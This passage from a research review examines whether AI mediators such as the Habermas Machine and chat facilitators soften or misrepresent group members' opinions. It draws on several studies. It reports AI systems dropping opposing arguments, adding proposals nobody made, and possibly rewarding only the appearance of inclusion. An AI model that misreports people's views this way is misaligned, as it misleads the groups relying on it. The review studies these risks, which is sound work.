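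The position moves toward supporting the cars, not toward the middle. The researchers saw other edits move in the same direction. In one, a student had set out both sides before concluding in favor, and GPT-5 mini's version left out most of the opposing arguments, which made the text more one-sided.

The models' edits increased both positive and negative language, so they didn't simply calm the writing either. Abdulhai and colleagues say in their introduction that the models roughly doubled both, but their detailed results show smaller increases. In general revisions, positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed such measures by less than 5%.

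These figures come from counting words that a standard dictionary associates with emotions, which may not match how emotional an essay feels. An essay that weighs "benefits" against "dangers" could score high for both positive and negative emotion and still sound detached. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60%, which fits a less personal style. The edits could therefore have made the essays sound more detached while adding emotional words. If so, the word counts don't necessarily contradict Ghafouri and Ferrara's finding that anger fades when a model writes for a person.

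The students are an imperfect comparison because they were revising their own work and knew what they meant. Comparing the models with a human copyeditor who received the same essays and comments would better show whether the models changed more than an outsider normally would.

### Is preference tuning responsible?

In these studies, tuned models tone down some strong opinions when they restate them, which supports part of the fourth link. But none of the studies compares a base model with its tuned version, so they can't show that preference tuning causes this.

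The softening could also come from ordinary text in the training data. News digests, minutes and encyclopedia entries usually report heated arguments in a calm voice, and a base model would learn to summarize the same way.

Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training would help show whether preference tuning makes its restatements softer. Researchers could get the base version to restate opinions by first showing it several opinions paired with restatements. These examples would affect its tone, so they should include angry opinions restated angrily as well as cautious ones restated cautiously. Researchers should give the tuned versions the same examples.

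People tend to drop expressions of uncertainty when they retell things, so a model that makes cautious texts firmer may only be doing what people do. In the relay study, Gemini also weakened bold texts, which doesn't fit this pattern. If a base model relayed bold texts without weakening them, later training would become a much more likely cause of the softening.

Designers can reduce some of the damage without knowing the cause. Cunningham and colleagues got fairer coverage of middle speakers when the model made separate notes on each speech before combining them. The notes recorded the speech's position, arguments and proposals, along with two or three quotes. This adds a round of rewriting, but participants could use the quotes to check whether "close down any firm that cheats" had been kept.

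## What happens when an AI mediates a real group

When an AI mediates a real group, people can object to how it restates their opinions. If it turns "close down any firm that cheats" into "consider better enforcement", the person who wrote the original can vote against the statement or ask for a correction. The fifth link is the claim that a bias toward moderate wording survives these checks. No trial with real groups has measured this directly, but several come close enough to show where a bias could get past them.

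### Predicting what each participant would approve

The best-known mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, grew out of a system that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. In total, 3,211 people in Britain took part. In groups of four or five, they wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model wrote candidate statements for the group, and the members rated each statement's quality and how much they agreed with it.

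An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of who will read it. Bakker and colleagues trained theirs to predict how much a particular participant would agree with a candidate statement, given the question and that participant's opinion. The system makes this prediction for every member of the group and combines the results. If all five members want a large rise in the minimum wage, a statement calling for one should score well, even if raters elsewhere would have preferred a balanced answer.

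How the system combines the predictions can also matter. This table uses invented predictions, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the five people who disagreed about the minimum wage. Everyone except the person who wants a large rise at once would like small firms to get a year's notice.

| Candidate statement | Large rise | Small rise | No change | Abolish | Regions decide | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
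| "Raise it sharply in January." | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 1 |
| "A balanced approach is needed." | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.6 | 4 |
| "Give small firms a year's notice of any change." | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.4 | 3 |

A system that picks the statement with the highest average rating would choose the year's notice, while one that tries to please the group's least satisfied member would choose the bland sentence, because nobody minds it much. Bakker and colleagues compared both rules, along with one in between, and found no reliable difference in how participants rated the results. The choice of rule may therefore matter less in practice than in this example.

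Personalized predictions don't entirely remove the influence of general taste. The model that wrote the candidates learned from earlier statements that participants had rated highly for quality, whether or not the participants agreed with those statements. If people think balanced statements are better written, the model will produce more of them. The reward model can only choose among the 16 candidates it is given, so it will select a bland statement if all of them are bland.

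To check whether the statements were generic, the researchers sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a 7-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. So the statements depended on what people had written. The gap is modest, perhaps partly because in about half the rounds the whole group was on the same side to begin with, so a statement based on some members' opinions would suit the rest.

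### One statement and the opinions behind it

Bakker and colleagues printed a randomly chosen statement from those written from three opinions for divided groups. The question was whether to lower the speed limit.

- One participant would leave the higher limits alone, but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced.
- Another wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution, wastes fuel and kills people.
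- The third thought the limits were mainly fine and liked the reduced ones around local schools and parks.

The statement begins, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate," and then calls for stricter enforcement, especially near schools, and more education about the effects of driving too fast.

Two of the three participants wanted at least some limits lowered, and the third approved of low limits near schools, so "Lower the limit where there are many pedestrians" would probably have been closer to their common ground. The model instead proposed a campaign to educate drivers, which none of the three had suggested and which is milder than what the person who wanted lower limits had asked for. A test that counted hedges would find little wrong with the statement's opening, because its wording is blunt.

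A single example can't show how often this happens. The three participants also had no chance to correct the statement, and giving participants that chance is the main thing the Habermas Machine added.

### The Habermas Machine step by step

The machine has two parts, a large model that writes statements and a much smaller reward model that predicts how participants will rank them. According to *habermas machine*, an online explainer that draws on the original paper's supplement, both started as base models. The machine therefore didn't get the preference tuning that chatbots get. Its only preference tuning was based on group members' judgments.

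In the experiments that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a round took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant, usually one of five, privately writes an opinion. The average length was 65 words.
2. The large model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. The reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
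4. The machine runs a simulated election with these predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the process until it has four statements.
5. The participants rank the four, and an election with their real rankings picks one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The machine uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those.
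8. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the voting rule lets a slight majority override a minority, and *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the design overvalues agreement.

The critiques made the statements more appealing to participants. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher than those that didn't.

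Critiques are also the participants' best protection against softening. Ranking helps only if the four statements differ, and they may not, because the same model writes all four. If all four use the phrase "consider reform", a participant who wrote "abolish it" has no stronger statement to rank first and can object only in a written critique.

Tessler and colleagues also compared versions of the machine with and without the extra training and the simulated election, to see how much each contributed to endorsement. In their 2026 follow-up, they say the simulated election contributed most. They didn't report whether the extra training made the wording milder. Researchers could find out by scoring statements that the base model and the trained model wrote from the same opinions for hedging. That would be the most direct test so far of whether preference tuning softens a mediator's statements.

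The results may not apply to a mediator that is just a chatbot with instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model, predicted people's rankings less accurately than the small reward model did.

### Were the statements bland?

The comparison with human mediators is some evidence that they weren't. In 75 groups of six, the researchers made one randomly chosen member the mediator, gave that person instructions, and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time.

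A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human ones. The ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarized the opinions fairly. The panel would be unlikely to have rated the machine's statements as more informative if most of them had been like "a balanced approach is needed".

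But the human mediators were amateurs, who may have written bland statements themselves. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, which left more room for information. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly even after an adjustment for length. These results don't show whether the machine's statements were as firm as the opinions they were based on, because they were compared with another mediator's text.

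Participants probably didn't reward vagueness much in their ratings either. Dong and colleagues analyzed data from these experiments and found that more ambiguous statements got weaker support and didn't win over opponents.

The machine did sometimes add its own ideas. *habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement mainly opposed compulsion. It also proposed that the government invest in voluntary ways to raise turnout, which no participant had mentioned. The speed-limit statement also included a mild measure that nobody had asked for. Such additions can be useful, but they don't represent the group's view until its members agree to them. The opinions and statements from the experiments are public, so researchers could count how often the machine adds such measures and check whether they are usually milder than what participants wrote.

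### What the minority's weight can and can't show

To measure how much influence the minority had on each statement, Tessler and colleagues used T5, a program that turns a text into 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they found the direction from "disagree" to "agree" in these numbers and measured how far along it each opinion and group statement lay. The opinions' scores correlated at 0.64 with the positions participants had reported in a survey, so the method captures much, but far from all, of what people think.

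They then treated each statement's score as a mixture of the two sides' scores:

- statement = w × minority + (1 − w) × majority

The minority's weight, w, was 0.29 for the first statements, which matches the minority's average share of the group, 29%. It rose to 0.36 for the revised statements. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the minority objected to the first statement and that the machine took the objections into account.

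That may well be what happened, but softening the majority's view would produce the same numbers. Suppose the majority's opinions score +1 and the minority's score −1. A minority weight of 0.29 then corresponds to a statement that scores 0.42, and 0.36 to one that scores 0.28. The score could fall from 0.42 to 0.28 because the machine added the minority's main objection, or because it changed "raise the minimum wage" to "consider raising the minimum wage" and still left the minority out. The formula counts any movement away from the majority as influence for the minority.

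The finding that 96% of the group statements scored between the group's most opposed opinions has the same weakness. In a divided group, a statement that takes no position would also score between them, so a machine that wrote only empty statements could pass this test.

In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect for a different reason: common ground often involves a new way of framing the issue, not just a blend of the original opinions.

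Groups that agree from the start would provide a better test. Of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments, 803 began with some disagreement, and in the other 244 everyone was on the same side. These groups have no minority to include, so if their statements still scored closer to the middle than their opinions did, softening would be the more likely explanation. People should read the texts as well, because the difference between a personal paragraph and a formal statement might affect the program's scores.

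### Moving toward the majority is not moving toward the middle

Participants also reported their positions before and after the discussions. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Among 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement didn't change.

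Opinion shifted more often toward the side that was already larger. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. This can take a group further from the center. If four of five members want a higher minimum wage and the fifth comes to agree, the group becomes more united but less centrist.

The researchers saw something similar in an online citizens' assembly they held with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77% to 85%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. On other questions, the minority view became the majority view. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

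These percentages show how many people are on each side, but not whether supporters became less firm. A group could become unanimous because everyone settled on a weaker version of the majority's view.

The researchers also found no sign that the machine's own lean had moved people. Groups whose statements favored one side didn't shift significantly more toward that side. But the test was fairly small, and it measured shifts toward "agree" or "disagree", so it would not have detected a push toward milder versions of both.

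Participants' answers at the end of each round are some of the better evidence that the statements didn't badly misrepresent their views. In 60.3% of cases, participants said their view hadn't changed, and in 66.6%, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. These percentages add up to 126.9%, so in at least 26.9% of cases participants gave both answers, reporting the same view but preferring the group's statement of it.

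Participants may have preferred the AI's statements partly because they were better written. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model were about as satisfied as those who wrote alone, even though the result sounded less like them. In the remaining third of cases, participants thought their own words had put it better.

### Chat facilitators and a charity budget

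People who chat with a facilitator have less time to check what it writes. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 879 participants and a real donation budget of $7,200. Groups of three divided money among nine charities, considering three charities at a time. In each round, the members privately chose a split, chatted for five minutes, and privately chose again. Groups whose members' final splits were more alike had more influence on where the money went.

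One study of 204 people compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, each given a short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The other study, of 675 people, used only Gemini. It compared a facilitator that summarized the discussion, one that looked for problems such as a single person dominating, and no facilitator.

The facilitators didn't significantly increase consensus. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summarizer and 7.1 with the problem-spotter. At least half the groups without a facilitator reached 100, which left little room for improvement. A facilitator might help more in a real dispute.

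Participants nevertheless preferred the facilitated discussions, and many said the AI made sure everyone was included. The transcripts and ratings don't support that claim. Members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, and in ratings given after each round, participants scored "I felt heard and understood" at an average of 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind.

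Because of this gap, a developer who trained a facilitator on which discussions people preferred could end up rewarding the appearance of inclusion. Parisi and colleagues warn about this and suggest that training on results for the whole group might work differently.

The facilitators also changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women got 3.8 percentage points less per round with the summarizer than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points less with the problem-spotter. Parisi and colleagues looked at charities separately only after seeing the data, so these results are exploratory.

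### Did the facilitators favor even splits?

In this task, a facilitator that favors balance might push groups toward giving each charity a third. Parisi and colleagues didn't measure how even the splits were, but the payouts allow a rough estimate for the women's fund.

Every group saw each of the nine charities once, so a charity that always got a third of the money in its round would receive a ninth of the total, or 11.1%. The women's fund received $712 of the $6,281 paid out in the second study, or 11.3%, which corresponds to an average of 34% per round. If the three conditions counted equally, the fund must have received about 37% without a facilitator, 33% with the summarizer and 32% with the problem-spotter. The facilitators therefore seem to have moved the fund's average share close to an even third.

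This is weaker evidence than it looks. An average of 33% could come from some groups giving the fund 60% and others giving it almost nothing. The payouts also gave more weight to groups with high consensus, which could distort the estimate. And a general push toward even splits should have taken the most from the most popular charity, Aid for Children in Remote Villages, which received the equivalent of 44% per round. But the largest shift in the study was the 5.5 points for the women's fund.

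The published transcripts, which the researchers chose as illustrations, point both ways:

- **Gemini** led a group of animal lovers who were considering 40/40/20 and 50/50/0. It asked whether anyone wanted to keep a small share for orphans, but it also turned 50/50/0 into a formal proposal, and the group accepted.
- **Claude** had a group in which one member wanted 70% for orphans and another proposed 40/30/30. It praised the second option as the "more balanced split", and the group agreed on it, though the member who wanted 70% had already begun to give way.
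- **GPT** offered an equal split as the first of three options before anyone had proposed anything. It then kept averaging people's numbers until time ran out.

Parisi and colleagues suggest a different mechanism. A participant's proposal may seem more official when a facilitator repeats it in a summary, even if it was unusual. This could move a group away from an even split as easily as toward it.

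The instructions could also have encouraged compromise. The summarizer's prompt included an example of suggesting "a midpoint or blended approach". The problem-spotter intervened 237 times to invite groups stuck between two options to explore a compromise. But it intervened 525 times to ask groups whether they really agreed, because it was also supposed to catch agreements that came too quickly. If the splits did become more even, these instructions would be at least as plausible a cause as preference tuning.

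### Summaries of a thousand opinions

In a mass consultation, people may not read the summary, and the model has far more to leave out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarize large sets of opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated the models' summaries on criteria that included how well the summaries represented them. The researchers used those ratings to train a small model to predict how well a summary represents a given opinion.

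To study minority opinions, they collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. All 18 models represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

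The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. For opinions picked at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the result.

A minority opinion can be moderate, so this doesn't show that models drop extreme views. One person who felt in the minority took a moderate position, writing that they weren't sure whether tariffs would do good or harm and that more data was needed. An opinion that the software picked out as unusual said that tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race. The people who felt in the minority and those the software picked out overlapped by less than 10%. A model that favored moderate wording should have represented the unsure person well. The study better fits a simpler explanation, that summaries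 leave out whatever is rare or unclear.

Some gap is also unavoidable. A short summary of 1,000 opinions can't cover the comment about race as fully as the views that hundreds of people share, and a human summarizer would have to make similar cuts. The study doesn't establish how large the gap would be in a fair summary. Its scores come from a trained model that agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), although the general-purpose chatbots the researchers tried as judges did much worse.

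The researchers suggest that developers could use their scoring model as a reward model to train better summarizers. This could improve coverage of minorities, but one of the four qualities the model scores is neutrality, which the researchers describe partly as "maintaining a balanced stance". If 95% of the opinions in a consultation oppose a tariff, a faithful summary is not balanced. A summarizer trained to score well on neutrality might learn to present the question as more open than it is, and preference tuning would then have caused a bias toward centrist-sounding statements.

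### Changed views and misreported views

AI dialogue can also make people's own views more moderate. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants on contentious American issues. In the main condition, an AI asked participants to spell out the arguments for their position. In other conditions, participants wrote reflections alone, had an AI help them manage their emotions, or had an AI correct their grammar.

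The questioning significantly moderated extreme positions on gun rules related to mental health. In the second experiment, which covered abortion, handguns and voter ID, people with extreme views again became more moderate. They also gave more to causes across the party divide and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion and was concentrated among people who started out less confident. A month later, it had lasted in some cases but not others.

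The AI in these experiments asked people questions and let them state their own positions, so a mediator misreporting their views can't explain the change. The transcripts suggest that people moderated their views because they gave more thought to other perspectives. Better arguments don't seem to have caused the change. The comparison conditions included another AI task, so merely using an AI doesn't explain the effect.

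Another Stanford working paper, *Beyond Moderation*, tested something closer to the Habermas Machine. Between rounds of an online discussion, an AI wrote consensus statements for participants to vote on and suggested what to discuss next. Participants preferred these discussions and their outcomes, and the effects were strongest among those who started with the most extreme views. Evidently, people with extreme views don't always resent an AI that looks for consensus. But they could like the process whether they really changed their minds or the statements glossed over their views.

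Telling these apart requires asking people privately what they think before and after the group statement. Suppose everyone in a group starts out wanting a large rise in the minimum wage, and the mediator writes that they want a small one.

| What members want before | Group statement | What members want after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise | Small rise | Large rise | The statement misreports the group |
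| Large rise | Small rise | Small rise | The statement was wrong at first, but members moved toward it |
| Large rise, then small rise after discussion | Small rise | Small rise | Members changed their minds, and the statement reports it correctly |

The second row is the most troubling for anyone who uses only before-and-after surveys. Members who can't see each other's opinions may read the statement, conclude that the others want only a small rise, and lower their own demands. The final survey would then make the statement look accurate, even though the mediator created the agreement by misreporting what members originally wanted.

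A third private survey, after the discussion but before anyone sees the statement, would distinguish between the last two rows. The Habermas Machine's participants have no discussion apart from the statements, so researchers could instead show some groups the usual statement and others a plain count of how many members hold each position. If only the groups that read the statement moderated their views, its wording or its account of the group would be the likely cause.

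## When a moderate statement is fair common ground

Even if a mediator pulls statements toward the middle, that isn't necessarily a fault. Its job is to find a statement the whole group can accept, and such a statement often falls between the group's opposing positions.

Suppose five people want minimum wages of $12, $14, $15, $18 and $20, and each would accept any figure within $4 of their own. The only figure all five would accept is $16. It is moderate and nobody's first choice, but it is specific, and a mediator that proposed it would be doing its job well.

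Now suppose each person would accept only figures within $3 of their own. The highest figure the first person would accept is $15 and the lowest the last would accept is $17, so no wage suits everyone. An accurate group statement has to include this disagreement. "We support a fair and balanced minimum wage" might still get five votes, but only because each person could take it to mean their own figure.

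The Habermas Machine's designers take a fairly relaxed idea of common ground from linguistics, where it means the claims people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't hold them as deep personal beliefs. By that standard, all five people can endorse $16 without being misrepresented. The designers also allow for statements that describe both what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees, which would suit the second case.

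### What the middle can get wrong

A position between two camps may be false or unjust. If one engineer thinks a bridge can carry 40 tonnes and another thinks it can carry 10, they would be unwise to settle on 25 without checking the calculations. If half a town wants to let a religious minority build a place of worship and the other half wants to forbid it, the town might compromise by allowing the building only where nobody can see it, but the minority could reasonably call that unfair.

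The middle also depends on who takes part and what they say. The five wages average $15.80, but if the person who wants $20 asks for $40 instead, the average rises to $19.80. A mediator that proposes the average therefore rewards people for exaggerating.

Vague statements may also win support by saying little. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, studied 44 American students who were trying to write popular policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should hire domestic applicants first. The most successful students could win a $50 bonus. GPT-4.1 used interviews with 90 people to predict how much they would support each draft. Some students could listen to the interviewees explain their views, while the others saw only how predicted support changed with each revision.

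One student in the second group said they tried to sound neutral by adding words that "kind of mask the meaning", and admitted making statements convoluted instead of considering more points of view. Predicted support rose from about 50% to between 70% and 75% in both groups, but the students who couldn't hear the interviews wrote statements that scored lower for quality. The difference in quality was of borderline statistical significance.

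But this isn't good evidence that vagueness wins votes. The students without the interviews averaged 1.57 on a 0-to-3 scale of specificity and the others averaged 1.68, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap in quality came from how often the statements acknowledged other people's views. GPT-4.1's predictions matched the interviewees' own answers 82% of the time, but Ravi and colleagues checked this only for two basic policies, not for the students' wording. Dong and colleagues used ratings from real participants and found that more ambiguous statements got weaker support. People may well try to win support by being vague, but there is little evidence so far that it works.

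### Critics of agreement as a goal

Some critics would object to the Habermas Machine even if all its statements were precise. *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, by Nicolás Palomo Hernández, argues that the machine puts too much weight on agreement. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after, thought people should settle political questions by giving each other reasons. On Palomo Hernández's reading, agreement is an ideal that guides this exchange, and a good discussion can end without it.

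The machine's participants don't have such an exchange, because they work in private and don't have to answer each other's arguments. Palomo Hernández concludes that the design "relegates humans to a secondary role".

In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández discuss the machine alongside the European Union's citizens' panels, where they think organizers left little room for political conflict. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the machine's results are statistically sound but questions whether deliberation should be automated. It argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

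The designers reply that the machine produces proposals that people can criticize, revise or reject, and that it should not force opinions to converge. They defend private mediation as a way to get honest opinions, but acknowledge that it may build less trust and empathy than a face-to-face meeting. They also report that participants often said they had learned about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one.

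These replies answer the objection about forced agreement better than the one about missing argument, because a participant can reject a statement without ever learning why someone else likes it. But a council that has to choose a minimum wage by Friday needs a decision as well as a good argument, and a statement everyone can accept helps it decide. The question is then how to tell whether a statement is broadly acceptable or only has majority support.

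### Giving minorities a veto

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes a formal test based on the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The idea is that a group of people can block a statement if they all prefer enough of the alternatives. The smaller the group, the more alternatives its members have to agree on. In the simplest version, where every statement has equal weight, a group can block a statement if:

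- share of statements that all its members prefer > 1 − the group's share of the people

With ten people and ten statements, three people make up 30% of the group, so they must all prefer more than 70% of the statements, which means the same eight.

| People acting together | Better statements they must agree on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot block anything |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 |

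The core consists of the statements that no group can block. For example, suppose seven of the ten people want a sharp rise in the minimum wage and three strongly oppose it. They rank ten statements, including these:

| Statement | Rank given by the seven | Rank given by the three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raise it sharply in January." | 1st | 10th | The three can block it |
| "Give small firms a year's notice of any change." | 2nd | 1st | Nobody can block it |
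| "A balanced approach is needed." | 3rd | 2nd | All ten can block it |

A majoritarian voting rule would choose the sharp rise. The Habermas Machine uses one called the Schulze method, which always picks a statement that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. The sharp rise wins every such vote by seven to three. The three people who lose these votes rank it last, but that doesn't change the result. In the veto test, they can block it because they all prefer the nine other statements.

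The bland statement also fails the veto test because all ten people prefer the year's notice, and one alternative that everyone prefers is enough to rule a statement out. The test therefore doesn't automatically favor vague compromises.

But this test can only compare a statement with the alternatives on the list. If the mediator had written another unpopular proposal instead of the statement about a year's notice, the seven would rank "A balanced approach is needed" second and the three would rank it first, so nobody could block it. A bland statement can pass just because the mediator didn't write a better one.

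### The choice of alternatives

A language model can write a practically endless number of statements, so the researchers weight each possible statement by how likely the model is to produce it. They also measure how badly a statement fails, using its critical epsilon (ε), the smallest amount that must be added to the right side of the blocking rule so that no group can block the statement. In the example, ε is 0.2 for the sharp rise, 0.1 for the bland statement and 0 for the year's notice.

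The weights can protect a minority. Suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a small group, and a slight majority of voters prefers the insult. The Schulze method would choose the insult. The machine's designers picked that method partly because adding copies of a statement doesn't change the result. This is normally an advantage, but here it makes the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one. Under the veto rule, any group of more than 1% of the voters could block the insult if they all preferred the 99 others.

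The same weights could also favor bland statements, because what a model tends to write would affect which voters have a veto. If 90% of what a model writes is cautious, slightly more than 10% of the voters could block a firm proposal by preferring all the cautious statements to it.

The researchers recognize that the source of the statements has to be broadly acceptable, and suggest that a base model might be neutral enough. They cite Rozado's finding that base models look more moderate than tuned ones. But that moderation may partly reflect random answers, and randomness would be a poor reason to trust a base model's choice of statements.

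The number of candidates also matters. The researchers prove that at least a share ε of all statements, by weight, has a critical epsilon no higher than ε. If a mediator draws 16 candidates, as the Habermas Machine does in each simulated election, the chance that none of them meets that standard is at most (1 − ε)^16. This falls to 5% when ε is about 0.17, so 16 candidates offer only a loose guarantee in the worst case. Reaching the same 5% with an ε of 0.05 would take 59 candidates. Identifying which candidate meets the standard takes even more, because the number needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

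### A statement written without reading anyone's opinion

To try out the test, the researchers simulated voters by having OpenAI's gpt-5-mini play 100 fictional adults at a time, drawn from a collection modeled on the US census. For each voter, the model wrote a statement on a topic such as abortion or health care, then ranked all 100 statements as that voter would. The researchers applied the voting rules to only 20 voters and 20 statements but scored the winners against all 100.

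On abortion, a rule designed to find statements in the veto core had an average critical epsilon of 0.0008, where lower is better. The Schulze method scored 0.0108. Plurality voting, which picks the statement ranked first most often, scored 0.0865, worse than choosing at random. The researchers report the same order of methods on real rankings, including some from the Habermas Machine experiments.

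They also had a GPT model write new statements. In the "blind" condition, the model received only the topic and had to write a "bridging statement" that represented a reasonable middle ground. In other conditions, it received 20 voters' statements and, in some cases, their rankings. The table shows the average critical epsilon for each kind of statement and for a randomly chosen statement by another fictional adult.

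| Topic | Random | Blind | Read statements | Read statements and rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0700 | 0.0103 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| Electoral College | 0.0100 | 0.0093 | 0.0108 | 0.0053 |
| Health care | 0.0108 | 0.0080 | 0.0090 | 0.0038 |
| Policing | 0.0100 | 0.0045 | 0.0128 | 0.0025 |
| Environment | 0.0073 | 0.0085 | 0.0168 | 0.0080 |
| Trust in elections | 0.0110 | 0.0200 | 0.0238 | 0.0095 |

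On abortion, the blind statements improved on a random statement by 89% as much as the statements the model wrote with full information. They also clearly beat random statements on policing, but they did about as well as random ones on three other topics and worse on trust in elections. On five of the six topics, the model did worse after reading 20 statements without the rankings than after reading nothing, although the differences were mostly small.

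The researchers conclude that the statements a language model writes as common ground fit the veto core well. The abortion result also supports the conclusion that generic middle-ground text can pass as consensus. The blind statements can't have reported what the voters thought, because the model had no information about their views. A low critical epsilon therefore shows that a statement is hard to block, but not that the mediator took anyone's views into account.

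This worked much less well when the voters were all on one side. With only conservative voters, the blind statements on abortion scored 0.2775, about twice as bad as a random statement (0.1360). A score that high could mean that all the voters preferred the same 28% of the alternatives. With only progressive voters, the blind statements scored 0.0185, compared with 0.2205 for a random one. The model's supposed middle ground on abortion was evidently much closer to what the simulated progressives wanted. Giving the model descriptions of the conservative voters lowered the score to 0.1065, so it could partly adapt to them.

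All these results depend on gpt-5-mini's estimates of what people prefer. If it rates bridging statements higher than real voters would, the blind ones will score too well. That is a real possibility, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial models used as judges rated vague answers higher than people did. The alternatives were also unusual, because the researchers had asked every simulated voter for "bridging" statements, so the blind statements seldom competed with a blunt demand. Because the prompt asked for a middle ground, the experiment can't show whether preference tuning would produce one unprompted.

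The blind condition would still make a good control in trials with real people. Researchers could have a model write one statement from a group's opinions and another from the topic alone, then ask the group to rate both without telling members which is which. If members liked the two equally, their approval of the first would be no evidence that it represented them.

### Several statements instead of one

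When a group is divided, a mediator can keep the disagreement visible by writing several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) describes a way to do this within a word limit. Each subgroup controls a share of the words in proportion to its size. If a large enough subgroup agrees on a statement, it can use its share of the words to include it, so a mediator can't replace the subgroup's view with something all its members like less.

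A list of opinions can also mislead if the space for each isn't proportional to its support. Suppose nine people hold one opinion, the tenth holds the opposite, and the limit is 100 words. A list with ten words for each side would include everyone, but a reader could think the group is evenly split. Boehmer and colleagues would require 90 words for the nine and 10 for the other person, which would prevent the false balance that a chatbot might create by always giving both sides a paragraph.

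Their system uses GPT-4o to write the statements and predict who would support them. It represented people better than four simpler methods did on drug reviews and opinions about improving a city. But a proportional list doesn't identify common ground. For the original five people with different views on the minimum wage, it might include their positions but leave out that four of them want a year's notice. A mediator could add a separate statement of what people share, with the number who support it.

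### Asking for a clear position

A simpler remedy is to change the instructions. The prompts in the veto-core experiments asked for "a reasonable middle ground", which encourages moderate wording. A designer could instead ask for one specific measure that as many members as possible would accept, and forbid general appeals to balance.

Telling the model to take a single stance would probably prevent some empty statements, but it wouldn't protect minorities, because the clearest position may be the majority's. It could also make matters worse when the group has no shared position. If nobody could agree on wages, for example, the model might pick $16 and present it as the group's view. The prompt should therefore let the model say that the group disagrees. The experiments didn't include such a prompt, so we don't know how well it would work.

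Some vagueness may come from models writing one small piece of text at a time. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) tried to write statements that suit the least satisfied member. They point out that a system considering only the next word may avoid commitment, because any definite word would displease someone. For example, "We should raise" might put off an opponent before the sentence gets to "only if small firms have a year to prepare". Looking several words ahead lets the system find the qualification that makes the sentence acceptable.

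Blair and Larson's methods that looked ahead or kept several drafts in progress scored better than choosing the best of four finished statements. The score measured how predictable a statement's words were to a model prompted with each person's opinion. Clichés are predictable, so this score could reward bland text. It was also only weakly related to the ratings people gave in a separate test. The results therefore don't show that looking ahead makes statements less vague.

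### Combining opinions before writing

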